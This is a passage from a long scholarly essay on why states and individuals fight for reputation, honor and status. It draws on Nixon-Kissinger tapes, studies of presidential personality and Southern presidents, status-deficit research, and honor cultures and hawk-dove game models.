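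Nixon and Kissinger discussed both domestic politics and foreign policy on August 3, 1972, in a conversation in which Nixon doubted that South Vietnam would survive. Nixon said that winning the election was terribly important, then asked whether the United States could still have a viable foreign policy if the North took over the South a year or two later. Kissinger answered that it could, as long as the collapse looked like the result of South Vietnamese incompetence. If Washington itself brought Thieu down within a few months, he said, even the Chinese wouldn't like it. He said a quick collapse wouldn't help much at home either, because opponents would say that the administration should have done it three years earlier.

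Nixon and Kissinger were speaking privately, and Kissinger didn't know about the tape. The passage about foreign policy is the best evidence that reputation was a real motive and not just a respectable excuse. It is also evidence against honor and sunk costs, because the two men were discussing a defeat that would look like someone else's fault. A president who felt bound to keep his word to Saigon, or who wanted to redeem the lives already lost, should not have been satisfied with that outcome.

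I think two motives kept the United States in the Vietnam War in its last years, and the record lets us partly separate them. Concern about observers abroad best explains why Nixon and Kissinger wanted a decent interval before Saigon fell, while the 1972 election best explains why they didn't want to leave as early as 1971. We can't tell from this evidence whether either motive would have been enough by itself.

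### Where the tests break down

Dafoe quotes the political scientists Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, who observe that domestic audiences "care about their country's reputation for resolve and national honor." If Americans would have punished Nixon for making the country look unreliable, then his fear of the election was partly an indirect concern for reputation, though the table would classify it entirely as domestic politics.

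Voters' reactions to a retreat may still show whether they care about reputation or something else. Those who worry about national reputation should mind a retreat less if foreign governments think it was sensible, while those who are angry about a wasted war or just dislike losing have no reason to care what foreign governments think. This test is hard to apply in practice because most voters hear what foreigners think from politicians who want their votes and may misrepresent it.

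Comparing public and private choices is also a less reliable way to detect reputational motives than it seems. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) told people about a chief executive whose company had nearly finished developing a product when a competitor launched a better one. People who believed their partner had chosen to finish the product anyway entrusted that partner with 29 percent more money than people who believed their partner had chosen to cut the losses. Escalating therefore brought a reputational reward, but for seeming trustworthy rather than tough. A further experiment with 1,589 participants varied whether the partner would see the choice, and found no detectable difference in how often people escalated.

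These people were not acting for the sake of reputation, according to the first row of the table. Dorison and colleagues suggest that they may already have internalized how others would judge them, and so behaved in private as they would in public. If this is right, a habit that people learned because it protects their reputation can persist where no reputation is at stake. A leader who has spent thirty years in politics has had time to acquire such habits, which would be almost impossible to distinguish from personal honor.

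If a government becomes less willing to leave a war as casualties mount, the reason could be sunk costs or reputation. Fighting can put more of a government's reputation at stake, as it did in Korea, so even one that ignored the dead and thought only about the next dispute might become more reluctant to leave. To separate the two, we would need cases in which observers never learned about the losses, or in which a large expense didn't make the commitment look any firmer.

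A test can also wrongly rule out a motive that was at work. Suppose a president wants to protect the country's reputation and win reelection, and either motive alone would be enough to keep the president fighting. After the election, the president still fights to protect the country's reputation, so the election seems never to have mattered. If foreign observers instead lost interest shortly before the vote, the president would still fight to win reelection, and we would wrongly dismiss reputation too.

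## Which leaders fight for reputation?

In 1983 two of President Reagan's senior advisers disagreed about whether American troops should stay in Lebanon. George Shultz, the secretary of state, cared a great deal about how leaving would affect America's reputation for resolve. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, generally believed that force was useful, but he argued for restraint because no vital interest was at stake.

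If some leaders care more than others about looking resolute, researchers can compare leaders instead of trying to infer any one leader's motives. But they need to measure how much each leader cares without relying on which wars that leader later fought.

### Self-monitoring and the use of force

Keren Yarhi-Milo's book *Who Fights for Reputation* (2018) attributes differences in leaders' willingness to fight for reputation to self-monitoring, the tendency to adjust one's behavior to the impression it makes. The psychologist Haslam explains in *Fighting for face* (2019) that low self-monitors behave much the same in front of every audience and value consistency, while high self-monitors adapt their behavior to the occasion and care more about status. The trait is partly genetic and changes little after childhood.

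Yarhi-Milo argues that looking resolute in a military crisis brings status, so high self-monitors should be more willing to use force to protect that image. *Roundtable XI-10* (Colgan, Martínez Machain and colleagues, 2019) contains reviews of her book by four political scientists and her reply. One reviewer, Rachel Whitlark, explains that in this theory leaders want to look resolute more for the satisfaction it brings than for any practical benefit. Such leaders might keep fighting even when they expect no future challengers, as long as someone is watching. This makes them somewhat different from the leaders in Schelling's theory, who defend their reputations out of calculation.

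The theory also includes hawkishness, a person's general belief that military force works. Hawks are often willing to fight for other reasons, so self-monitoring should affect them less than it affects doves. A dove who is a high self-monitor doubts that force achieves much but may still use it to avoid looking weak, usually after trying something else. Weinberger, by contrast, was a hawk who saw little point in fighting for appearances.

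Yarhi-Milo and Joshua Kertzer used survey experiments in the United States and Israel to test how hawkishness and self-monitoring affect willingness to fight for reputation. They measured both traits, described a hypothetical crisis, and reminded some participants that the international community was watching. Among doves who got the reminder, high self-monitors were significantly more willing to fight for reputation than low self-monitors. The hawks' willingness to use force hardly changed. Yarhi-Milo reports that participants' written explanations pointed to concern about resolve rather than another kind of status.

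Another reviewer, Michael Poznansky, pointed out that the experiment did not vary the stakes. A hawk like Weinberger should be willing to fight when the stakes are high but not when they are trivial, so the result for hawks supports the theory only if participants assumed that a lot was at stake.

### Rating the presidents

Because presidents don't take personality tests, and most of those she studied were dead, Yarhi-Milo asked 68 presidential historians to fill in the standard self-monitoring questionnaire on behalf of a president they had studied closely. She asked them to think of him as he was before he took office, without hinting in the instructions that she was interested in foreign policy. She measured hawkishness separately, from the presidents' speeches.

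The survey covered the eleven presidents from Truman to George W. Bush. Kennedy, Johnson, Reagan and Clinton scored as high self-monitors, and Ford, Carter and George H. W. Bush as low ones. Whitlark writes that the other four cannot be classified, although Haslam describes two of them, Truman and Nixon, as low self-monitors.

Yarhi-Milo then counted militarized interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. After she controlled for domestic and international conditions, high self-monitors both took part in and started nearly twice as many disputes as low self-monitors. Their disputes were also more likely to end well for the United States. The pattern held in both parties, and none of the five broad traits that psychologists most often measure had the same effect.

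The difference is large, but it rests on only seven classified presidents. If four of them were labeled "high" at random, the labels would fall on the four most dispute-prone presidents one time in 35. No result from seven presidents could be clearer than that. Studying more disputes under each president doesn't solve the problem, because those disputes also share everything else about that president. The ratings may also be less independent of the disputes than they look, because a historian who knows that Reagan invaded Grenada may struggle to judge him only on his earlier years.

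Ford doesn't fit the theory well. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cited his response to the seizure of the Mayaguez as a sacrifice for reputation, yet the historians rated him a low self-monitor. One exception can't refute a claim about tendencies, but it matters more when the low group has only three presidents. Carla Martínez Machain also points out that no president met the criteria for a hawk with low self-monitoring, so the comparison is largely between two kinds of dove. She suggests using statistical simulation to estimate how a low self-monitoring hawk would have behaved.

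### Carter, Reagan and Clinton

Yarhi-Milo also used records of deliberations to check whether presidents were thinking about reputation. She chose Carter as a dove with low self-monitoring, Reagan as a hawk with high self-monitoring and Clinton as a dove with high self-monitoring.

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, argued that American credibility required a tough response. Carter did become tougher, but Yarhi-Milo finds that he never accepted Brzezinski's argument about credibility. Reagan increased aid to the Afghan rebels and wanted to keep troops in Lebanon until pressure at home forced him to withdraw them. In Somalia, according to Haslam, Clinton's concern for America's reputation helped keep troops there even as the mission became deeply unpopular.

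Whitlark doubts that personality is needed to explain all of this. Carter put arms control talks with Moscow first, which could account for his restraint in an earlier crisis in the Horn of Africa. He hardened his position on Afghanistan once he thought American interests were in danger. Reagan might have armed the rebels simply because he wanted to defeat the Soviet Union. Yarhi-Milo tried to avoid this ambiguity by leaving out crises that involved important national interests. Whitlark objects that leaders decide for themselves what counts as a national interest, and that the excluded crises matter most for policy.

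In her reply, Yarhi-Milo concedes that her data on disputes do not include how much was at stake. She used the opponent's strength and the region as rough substitutes, and argues that high self-monitors should be more motivated to fight whatever the stakes. She agrees that a finer test would help. The Carter case is the most persuasive of the three, because Brzezinski made the reputational argument directly to Carter, who wasn't moved by it.

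### Presidents from the South

*Honor and War* (Dafoe and Caughey, 2016) compares U.S. presidents from the South, a well-studied culture of honor, with other U.S. presidents, a comparison that requires no personality ratings. People who grow up in such a culture learn that a man loses standing if he lets an insult pass, so a Southern president should find it harder to back down.

All these presidents led the same country, so lasting differences between nations can't explain the results. It is also plausible that Southerners did not systematically come to power when war was more likely. Voters rarely choose a president for his foreign policy, crises are hard to foresee on election day, and three of the Southerners, including Lyndon Johnson, took office because a president from outside the South died.

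ScienceBlog's *U.S. presidents from the South more likely to use force* covers 36 presidents, 11 of them Southern, and 215 disputes between the United States and a single opponent from 1816 to 2010. A president counted as Southern if he was born and raised in the South, or if he was either born or raised there and also made his early political career there. Once a dispute had become militarized, the United States was twice as likely to use force under a Southern president. Disputes under Southern presidents also lasted twice as long on average and were three times as likely to end in an American victory.

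An earlier version in Dafoe's dissertation describes the tests in detail, using data on 192 such disputes through 2001. Southern presidents got into disputes no more often than others, at about 1.6 a year. Only four of the 192 ended in an American defeat, so Southern presidents' extra victories came almost entirely in place of draws. Disputes still unresolved when a president left office counted as draws.

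The 192 disputes are not independent pieces of evidence, because one president may be responsible for many of them. Dafoe and Caughey therefore used a permutation test. They repeatedly shuffled the label "Southern" among the presidents and counted how often the shuffled groups differed at least as much as the real ones. This happened 3.2 percent of the time for the use of force, 8.3 percent for duration, 4.5 percent for outcomes, and 3 percent for the three results together.

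Dafoe and Caughey also matched each Southerner with another president who took office in similar circumstances, such as the same era and a similar record of recent wars. Some versions also matched on party, time in office, the economy or military service. Truman and George W. Bush were hard to classify, so they ran the tests with each classification. In all, they tested 96 combinations of these choices. The median probability of getting a result at least as strong by chance was 6.7 percent, slightly above the usual 5 percent cutoff, even though the tests counted only differences in the predicted direction.

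The results are fairly consistent, but they are based on few presidents. In the version with the most controls, seven non-Southerners were the matches for eleven Southerners. Martin Van Buren was the match for Madison, Monroe and Polk.

### Kennedy and Johnson

Dafoe and Caughey illustrate their argument by comparing John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, consecutive Democratic presidents who faced many of the same problems. Chicago Policy Review's *Lyndon B. Johnson and John F. Kennedy* summarizes the comparison. Kennedy, from Massachusetts, avoided war over Soviet missiles in Cuba and chose not to fight the Communists in Laos. Johnson sent troops into the Dominican civil war, reacted forcefully to a clash over flags in Panama and escalated in Vietnam. Arguing for a harder line toward the Soviet Union, he recalled that when a rattlesnake reared up on a Texas road, you had to "take a stick and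 chop its head off."

Vietnam is the most important part of the comparison and also the most uncertain. Kennedy died in November 1963, before South Vietnam's near-collapse forced the choice that Johnson faced in 1965. The historian Fredrik Logevall thinks Kennedy would not have escalated as Johnson did, partly because Kennedy didn't see the war as a test of his manliness, but nobody can check this.

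Southern senators fit the theory rather well. Richard Russell of Georgia was wary of getting into Vietnam, but said that once you have committed the flag, "there's no turning back." Southern leaders in Congress became the firmest opponents of withdrawal. This matches the statistical finding that Southern presidents don't enter more disputes but are slower to leave them.

Self-monitoring can't explain why Kennedy and Johnson behaved differently, because both scored high. The two studies sort the seven classified presidents in different ways:

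| | Southern | Not Southern |
|---|---|---|
| High self-monitor | Johnson, Clinton | Kennedy, Reagan |
| Low self-monitor | Carter | Ford, George H. W. Bush |

Kennedy is Dafoe and Caughey's example of restraint, but Haslam names him and Reagan as the presidents who started the most disputes in Yarhi-Milo's data. Both could be true if Kennedy readily made threats but stopped short when a crisis became dangerous. The evidence conflicts most clearly over Carter, whose upbringing suggests he should have cared a lot about looking resolute but whose personality suggests the reverse.

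Kenneth Schultz, the fourth reviewer, worries that such studies are multiplying without forming a coherent explanation. He notes that Johnson might have escalated because he was a Southerner, was a high self-monitor, had little combat experience, or thought most threats came from foreign aggression. Yarhi-Milo answers that she checked whether Southern culture could explain her results and found that it could not. How these traits combine in one person remains an open question.

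### What else is different about Southern presidents?

Dafoe and Caughey considered several other explanations. Racism might have led Southern presidents to underestimate non-white opponents, but non-white opponents made up a slightly larger share of disputes under non-Southern presidents. Matching presidents by party didn't change the pattern much. The South's traditional distrust of a strong central government and a standing army should have made its presidents less inclined to use force.

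The South's admiration for the military is harder to rule out as an explanation. Dafoe and Caughey argue that presidents who simply liked fighting would have got into more disputes, and Southern presidents did not. But foreign governments might have been more careful not to provoke a president who seemed eager to fight, which would have kept the number of disputes down.

Even if Southern honor is the cause, we can't use these results to separate a sense of honor from concern for reputation. Dafoe and Caughey model both as a single aversion to backing down and deliberately leave its source open.

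### New leaders and narcissistic ones

Dafoe's work on time in office comes closer to separating the two motives, reputation and honor, although it is a dissertation chapter, not a journal article. He compared the same leaders at different points in their time in office, so differences in upbringing and personality can't explain the results. New leaders have the most to gain from building a reputation, but there is no obvious reason for a sense of honor to fade over a leader's term.

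Dafoe predicted that leaders early in their time in office would be more likely to use force once a dispute had become militarized, would have longer and deadlier disputes, would win more often and would be more likely to honor their security commitments. He found support for all five, most of it statistically significant. Inexperience might explain why new leaders fight longer, but not why they win more. Domestic politics is harder to rule out, because a leader's hold on power also changes over time. Some leaders start with a weak hold on power and can expect to last longer once they have survived for a while, so the prediction could be reversed for them.

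Some leaders may be protecting only their own reputations. In the working paper *Leader Narcissism, Inflated Self-Image Maintenance, and War Duration*, Harden argues that narcissistic presidents prolong wars because they need outcomes that make them look like winners. They believe their own toughness can turn a war around, ignore bad news from the front, and take it personally when an enemy refuses to compromise. Harden distinguishes them from Southerners and high self-monitors, who care about the country's reputation as well as their own.

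Harden found that more narcissistic presidents fought longer wars, but his data include only eleven American wars between 1897 and 2008. He found no clear effect of narcissism or any other factor in most versions of a statistical model that assumes less about how long wars usually last. Franklin Roosevelt scored high on narcissism and was president for most of the country's involvement in the Second World War, which would have been hard for any president to end quickly.

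Harden also contrasts Eisenhower's handling of Korea with Nixon's handling of Vietnam. Eisenhower got an armistice about six months after taking office, but Stalin's death in the meantime had made a settlement easier. Nixon faced a much more stubborn opponent in Hanoi.

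## Is the pursuit of status a separate cause of conflict?

Yarhi-Milo's high self-monitors want to look resolute because it raises their status. A government can also fight for status directly, even when nobody has tested its resolve.

A reputation for resolve is a prediction about how a government will behave. Status is a rank, so one state can rise only if another falls. Two governments that fight each other to exhaustion may both come out looking more resolute, but if they were fighting over third place, only one of them can have it. (Status can also mean membership in a group, such as the great powers. Dafoe and colleagues note that a newcomer to a large group may cost the existing members very little.)

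This makes fights over rank especially wasteful. If both sides value the place equally, they are in the worse case of the war of attrition described earlier, where the winner gains only what the loser loses.

Status also requires recognition by a group, while a reputation can exist in the mind of a single opponent. Barry O'Neill makes this point about status in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23* (Levy, Barnhart and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Jonathan Renshon's book *Fighting for Status*. He writes that it makes no sense to say you have high status in a group but no one realizes it. A state that wants to raise its status therefore needs to do something that everyone sees.

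### Two motives, two different wars

Suppose a rising state has enough troops for only one campaign. A weak neighbor has just moved its border posts two miles into an empty valley that the state claims. Across the sea, an old empire holds a port the state has never claimed. The empire's army has been decaying for years, but everyone still treats the empire as the state's superior.

A government that wants a reputation for resolve should send its troops to the valley. The land is worthless, but other neighbors are waiting to see whether the border posts stay. An attack on the empire would show them much less about what happens to those who challenge the government.

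A government that wants status has more reason to attack an empire than a weak neighbor. Everyone expects it to beat the neighbor, so winning that war would not raise its rank. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that raising a state's status may take a dramatic event, such as a military victory over a higher-status opponent.

Japan's war with China in 1894–95 resembles the second choice. Jack Levy, who introduces the roundtable, and Andrew Greve argued that Japan fought China mainly to win recognition as a great power. Japan most wanted to impress the European powers.

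Germany behaved in a similar way over Morocco. In 1905 France tried to tighten its hold on North Africa without consulting Germany. The Germans did not want to acquire Morocco, but they threatened war then and again in 1911 because they wanted Britain and France to treat them as a world power. They also tried to make sure any concessions became public. Yet neither crisis led to fighting, and Germany gave up its naval race with Britain in 1911–12. Levy remarks that one could read this period as the story of a great power unwilling to fight for status.

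### How Renshon measures rank

Renshon argues that states become aggressive because of a status deficit, the gap between the rank others give them and the rank they think they deserve. A low-ranked state that doesn't think it deserves a higher rank has no deficit.

Renshon measures the rank a state actually has using records of which countries sent diplomats to which others. Earlier researchers counted the diplomats each state received, so an ambassador from Togo counted as much as one from the United States. Renshon instead uses PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. It divides each state's score equally among the states where it posts diplomats. A state with a score of 8 and embassies in four countries adds 2 points to each of their scores, while a state with a score of 1 and the same four embassies adds a quarter of a point to each. Since every score depends on the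 others, the calculation starts with equal scores and repeats until they settle.

Renshon also had to decide which countries each state compares itself with. He reasons that embassies are expensive, so governments concentrate them in the countries they consider their peers. He therefore uses a second algorithm to find communities of states with unusually dense diplomatic ties. Each state belongs to one community in any given year.

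He uses a state's material capabilities to estimate the rank it expects. A state that ranks third in its community in capabilities but seventh in diplomatic standing has a deficit of four places.

Renshon's *Status Deficits and War* (2016) reports that states with larger status deficits were significantly more likely to start wars and militarized disputes. A state's deficit within its own community predicted conflict better than its deficit in the world as a whole. The link was stronger for small states than for major powers, whose local deficits seemed to have no effect on how often they started disputes. When Renshon compared major powers only with one another, he found a link with disputes and a weaker one with wars.

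One of the reviewers, Robert Trager, observes that the results show no effect before the First World War and a robust one in each period after it. This is odd, because historians usually think that governments cared most about status before the war.

Renshon also ran experiments with a game in which it never paid to put in more money. People he had prompted to think about threats to their status put in more, and so did a group of political and military leaders. The prompt had little effect on those who felt powerful. These results suggest that concern for status can prolong a losing effort as well as start one. Renshon argues that this concern helped lead Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, to send more troops into Yemen's civil war in the 1960s.

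### Does fighting improve a state's rank?

Renshon found that starting a conflict improved a state's diplomatic rank over the next five and ten years, and that winning did too. States that started a conflict and won gained only moderately more than states that just started one. Joslyn Barnhart, another reviewer, suggests that a state may rise by acting like a high-ranking one, because starting a conflict shows how highly it thinks of itself and how much it will risk for recognition, whether or not it wins.

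But Ward (2020), in *Status from fighting*, traces Renshon's result to a statistical error, so there may be no effect to explain. Powerful states differ from weak ones in many ways, and Renshon adjusted for this with a standard index of national capabilities. He assumed that diplomatic rank changes in a straight line as capabilities increase, but Ward shows that it doesn't. If powerful states also start more disputes, this mistake can make changes in rank that are related to power look like effects of the disputes. When Ward corrected it, the benefit of starting a dispute disappeared and the benefit of winning one shrank.

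Ward's correction doesn't change the finding that states with status deficits start more conflicts, but it means that many of them may have fought for higher status they were never going to get.

### Lebow's count of wars

For *Why Nations Fight* (2010), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow listed 94 wars since 1648 that involved great powers or states trying to become great powers. He identified who started each war and judged their motives, choosing among security, material advantage, standing, revenge and domestic politics. In his summary for E-International Relations, also titled *Why Nations Fight*, he says that standing was a primary or secondary motive in 62 of the wars. He attributes 19 to security, 11 to revenge and 8 to material interest.

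The categories come from a theory of motivation that Lebow takes from Plato and Aristotle. Besides appetite and reason, people have what the Greeks called spirit, a need for self-esteem that they satisfy by winning the approval of those who matter to them. States have no feelings, but their leaders and citizens feel better about themselves when their state wins. Lebow treats both standing and revenge as expressions of spirit.

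Lebow's count is weaker evidence about status than it seems. He had no category for a reputation for resolve, so he had to put a war fought to deter later challenges in another category, perhaps standing or security. His list also leaves out wars among small states, and we would expect great and rising powers to care most about world rank. The count also conflicts with Renshon's results, because many of the wars took place before 1914 and Renshon finds no effect of status deficits in that period.

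Lebow also proposes that rising and dominant powers prefer to attack declining ones and rarely attack each other, according to Christopher Coker's review, *Why Nations Fight by Richard Ned Lebow* (2011). A status-seeker would do this in the example of the old empire, but a government that only wanted territory would also prefer an opponent whose army was in decline.

Lebow (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book on 88 uses of force since 1945, argues that war no longer brings status and that the great powers have been among the last to learn this. In his earlier study, initiators won only about half their wars and achieved their political goals in about a quarter. War is a poor way to gain status if victory raises a state's rank only slightly and merely starting a conflict doesn't raise it at all.

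### Humiliation and attacks on third parties

Renshon thinks states fight for status because it often makes strategic sense. Barnhart has emphasized anger more. In her earlier work, which Levy summarizes, she argues that states are especially likely to compete for status after public humiliation or disrespect. She tested the idea on the European scramble for African colonies, and *Humiliation and Third-Party Aggression* (2017) extends it to attacks on states that had no part in the humiliation.

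Such attacks help distinguish status from a reputation for resolve. France lost Alsace and Lorraine to Germany in 1871 and took over Tunisia ten years later. If French leaders had wanted to convince Germany that they would resist its next demand, Tunisia was a strange place to do it, particularly as Bismarck had encouraged them to go there. The conquest makes more sense as a way to show that France was still a great power, since colonies were a mark of that rank. (France also had financial interests in Tunisia and wanted to keep Italy out.)

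Humiliation doesn't always lead to aggression, and Barnhart recognizes that states can respond peacefully to a loss of status. When they do attack, either rage or a calculated attempt to regain rank can lead to the same war.

### Is status just another name for power?

The classical realists of the mid-twentieth century thought prestige mattered but, as Larson, Paul and Wohlforth note, usually treated it as a reflection of military power. If the realists were right, "status deficit" may only be a new name for something familiar.

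Trager shows how this could happen in Renshon's data. Suppose a state is fifth in both power and diplomatic rank, then industrializes and becomes third in power. If its diplomatic ties stay the same, it now has a deficit of two places. If it then attacks another state, it may be doing so because it feels undervalued or because it now expects to win. Many scholars already expected rising powers to fight more, and Renshon's statistics do not rule out that the rise itself produces the result.

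The same problem affects Renshon's finding about targets. Dissatisfied states attacked opponents that were weaker relative to themselves than satisfied states did. But he defines a dissatisfied state as one with more power than its rank would suggest, so such states would tend to be stronger than their opponents even if they chose opponents at random.

Trager also doubts that embassies measure rank very well. In the data for 1817, Bavaria ranks first in the world and England fifth. Prussia, which would soon dominate Germany, ranks fifth among the German states, and the algorithm leaves Austria out of both the German community and the community of great powers. Renshon agrees that the method misplaces some states, partly because it assigns each state to only one community, but he thinks it does well enough overall. It does pick out the American and Soviet blocs of the Cold War. Errors like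 those for 1817 might also explain why Renshon finds no effect before the First World War.

Renshon's experiments are a better answer to the claim that status is only power, because he prompted some participants to think about their status without changing anyone's military strength. The results show that status concerns can make people escalate in a game, but not how often they cause wars. O'Neill's example from outside the laboratory is Vladimir Putin's 2018 announcement of a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Russia could already destroy the United States in retaliation for any attack, so the weapons didn't change the military balance. O'Neill thinks their appeal was probably prestige.

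Status is even harder to tell apart from reputation. On July 24, 1914, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, warned that if Russia abandoned Serbia it would "have to take second place among the Powers." Renshon concludes that the crisis was mostly about status for Russian leaders. Levy and William Mulligan think those leaders feared for the balance of power and for Russia's reputation for resolve. They note that Sazonov, in his report to the tsar the next day, wrote little about status or honor and a lot about keeping Austria from dominating the Balkans. His warning fits either reading, because a great power that backs down may lose its rank and also invite another demand.

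### Remedies for one motive and not the other

Other states can satisfy a status-seeker by recognizing it, for example by giving it a seat at a conference or admitting it to an important organization. Renshon found that states with more memberships in international organizations had higher status, particularly from 1961 to 2001. *Status inconsistency in non-democratic regimes and the import of major weapon systems* (Johnson and Shreve, 2023) suggests that some states with less status than they have earned also seek status by buying advanced weapons, and that conflict is a last resort.

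Lebow proposes having more status rankings. Canada, Japan and the Scandinavian countries claim standing on grounds unrelated to military strength. With several rankings, a state can rise in one without pushing a rival down in the one the rival cares about.

None of this does much for a government that fears looking weak. A seat at the conference doesn't change what opponents will conclude if the government gives way in the next crisis. It may even make the problem worse, because observers expect high-ranking states to stand firm in more places. Such a government benefits when observers have a reason to treat its retreat as a special case, or when few of them notice the retreat. But a quiet settlement does little for a state that wants higher status, which is why Germany wanted concessions made to it in public.

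Deterrence has a similar limit, because a government that fights only to discourage challenges can stop when the challenges stop. A government that wants a higher rank may go looking for an opponent, since being left alone does not raise its rank.

The same dispute can also involve both motives. If Britain and France had offered Germany a say over Morocco before 1905, they would have lost a little rank. After Germany threatened war, the same offer would also have looked like backing down. Governments therefore lose the least by granting recognition before anyone demands it by force, but that is usually when they see the least reason to grant it.

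## Why do feuds, duels and gangs kill over insults?

In April 1803 two Newfoundland dogs fought in Hyde Park, and their owners quarreled. That evening one owner, Captain James Macnamara of the Royal Navy, shot and killed the other, Colonel Robert Montgomery, in a duel. Macnamara told the court that he could not lead men into danger if they thought he had accepted disgrace to keep himself safe. Lord Nelson testified to his good character, and the jury acquitted him.

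Dulles later gave much the same reason for holding Quemoy. But most private people, unlike governments, have courts and police above them. Killing over an insult is common only in certain places and among certain groups.

### Where an insult is dangerous

Shackelford (2005), in *An Evolutionary Psychological Perspective on Cultures of Honor*, says that men come to defend a reputation for toughness with violence in societies where property is easy to steal and nobody punishes the thief. Herders are the usual example. Their flocks, unlike wheat fields, can be driven off in one night, and the nearest judge may be days away.

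Neighbors also matter because they watch and talk. If a man beats a thief and nobody hears of it, he has saved his sheep this time but has deterred nobody else. *Honor in the Wild* describes the Sarakatsan shepherds of Greece, among whom a man's reputation for manliness keeps others from touching his family or his property.

In these conditions, an insult is an easy way to find out what a man will put up with. If he lets it pass, his neighbors may conclude that he would also let a theft pass, so he has a reason to respond to the insult as he would to a theft.

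*The Evolutionary Basis of Honor Cultures* supports the weak-government part of this explanation with simulations in which honor cultures survived when the authorities were ineffective, even in very harsh environments. The prevalence of honor cultures and that of aggressive cultures also depended on each other, much as the numbers of foxes and rabbits do.

### How bystanders can make fights more common

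Biologists study such disputes with the hawk-dove game. Two animals compete for a resource worth *v*. A hawk fights for it, and a dove gives way to a hawk. If two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning *v* and an even chance of losing *c*, which is larger than *v*. If two doves meet, each has an even chance of getting the resource, and neither is hurt.

*Eavesdropping and animal conflict* (Johnstone, 2001) added eavesdroppers to the hawk-dove game. An eavesdropper knows how its opponent's last encounter ended, and it plays dove against a winner and hawk against a loser. In the model, all animals are equally strong, meet at random, and never meet the same opponent twice. The strategies that do best become more common over time.

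Johnstone found that eavesdropping leads to more fights, even though eavesdroppers use what they know to avoid dangerous opponents. *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* (Baker, Dall and Rankin, 2012) gives formulas for the resulting mix of strategies. Suppose that winning the resource adds 10 to an animal's payoff and losing a fight subtracts 20. Without eavesdroppers, half the animals are hawks and half are doves, so a quarter of encounters turn into fights. With eavesdroppers, the population settles at 50 percent hawks, 40 percent eavesdroppers and 10 percent doves, and about 44 percent of encounters turn into fights. The average payoff per encounter falls from 2.5 to about 0.6.

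Fights become more common because a victory now also helps the winner in its next encounter. When a hawk that won its last encounter meets an eavesdropper, the eavesdropper backs off and the hawk gets the full 10. A hawk that lost has to fight, and ends up 5 worse off on average. Because eavesdroppers are 40 percent of opponents, this difference of 15 makes having won worth an extra 6 on average in the next encounter. This is another form of the reputational gap in the war of attrition. Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals* quotes Johnstone's explanation that a winner's reputation "effectively adds to the value of the contested resource."

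The result depends on all the animals being equally strong. If some are stronger than others, a weak one has good reason to avoid any opponent it has seen win, so eavesdropping can reduce the number of fights.

McElreath (2003), in *Reputation and the evolution of conflict*, adapted the hawk-dove game to human honor. He found that a strategy based on opponents' reputations does well if the prize is large compared with the harm from losing a fight, communities are stable, and people know each other's reputations well but not perfectly. Under these conditions, reputations may make people more willing to fight but lead to fewer fights. Animals in Johnstone's model instead fight more, because a reputation lasts only until the next encounter and they have to keep winning it back.

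### When does a tough reputation spread?

*Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (Berger and De Silva, 2021) shows that it matters how much the neighbors know. In its model, a passerby can take an owner's property or leave it. If the passerby takes it, the owner can yield or fight, and a fight hurts them both. This is the chain store's problem, except that the passerby must give up a little to learn the owner's reputation.

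If passersby can learn only how an owner responded to the last theft, deterrence can become the norm, unless nearly all passersby steal and nearly all owners yield at the start. If they can learn how often the owner fights, deterrence breaks down. Owners then fight just often enough to make stealing unattractive, which is half the time if a fight does as much harm as the property is worth. Once all owners do this, their reputations are so similar that nobody bothers to check them. Owners then gain nothing by fighting, so they stop.

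This may help explain why codes of honor are so strict. Where a man's reputation depends on his latest response, one unanswered insult can destroy it, however many he has answered before.

de Courson, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2023), in *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?*, look at where the thieves come from. Each person in their model has some level of resources and suffers badly below a certain threshold. Stealing loses on average, but it may be the only quick way back above the threshold, so desperate people steal. They prefer victims who don't look tough. Everyone else chooses between submitting and being violent, which makes them look tough but leads to fights with other violent people.

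People benefit from being violent when theft is common. They also benefit when almost everyone else is violent, because thieves target the few who aren't. Once about 3 percent of the population is desperate, everyone in the model either steals or is violent. If poverty then falls, the population can stay violent for a long time, since the first people to become peaceful would attract all the thieves. So two equally poor neighborhoods can have very different levels of violence because one used to be poorer.

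### Insults in the American South

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued in *Culture of Honor* (1996) that herders from the fringes of Britain brought such norms to the American South. According to *Honour across borders*, the South has historically had more homicides arising from arguments than the North.

Cohen, Nisbett and their colleagues tested the idea on white male students at the University of Michigan. A man secretly working for the researchers bumped into each student in a corridor and called him an "asshole." Observers judged 85 percent of the Southerners to be more angry than amused, compared with 35 percent of the Northerners. In a second experiment, the stress hormone cortisol rose by 79 percent in insulted Southerners and by 42 percent in Southerners who were not insulted. Among Northerners, it rose by 33 percent with the insult and 39 percent without it.

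In the third experiment, a very large man walked toward the student down a narrow corridor. Southerners normally stepped aside when he was about nine feet away, but those who had been insulted waited until he was about three feet away. The insult made little difference to when Northerners stepped aside. Southerners insulted in front of a witness also expected the witness to think they were less manly, which suggests that they were worried about their reputations and not just angry.

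These experiments involved about 400 students at one university, and the Southerners among them had chosen to leave the South. Some other measures, such as how students completed half-finished words, showed no regional difference. Nobody hit anyone, and Nisbett and Cohen acknowledged that getting from these reactions to killing requires extrapolation.

Kim and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Observing the Southern US Culture of Honor Using Large-Scale Social Media Analysis*, looked for the same pattern in arguments on the online forum Reddit. They used a language model to find personal attacks and to sort users by region. When Southerners replied to an attack, they attacked back 28.6 percent of the time, compared with 23.0 percent for other Americans. But Southerners were hardly more likely to post attacks in general. This resembles the finding that Southern presidents entered no more disputes than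 other presidents but used force more often during them.

The Reddit result is rather fragile. Only 292 Southerners replied to an attack, and they averaged more than nine such replies each, so a few quarrelsome people could account for much of the gap. When each user counts equally, the gap shrinks to 25.3 against 20.6 percent. Southerners are still more likely to retaliate in Kim and Guerzhoy's statistical model, which allows for differences between users. But Kim and Guerzhoy had to find users' locations by looking up their usernames on X, where the same name may belong to someone else. Retaliating on Reddit also doesn't protect anyone's cattle from theft, so if the difference is real, it probably reflects a habit that has outlived its original purpose.

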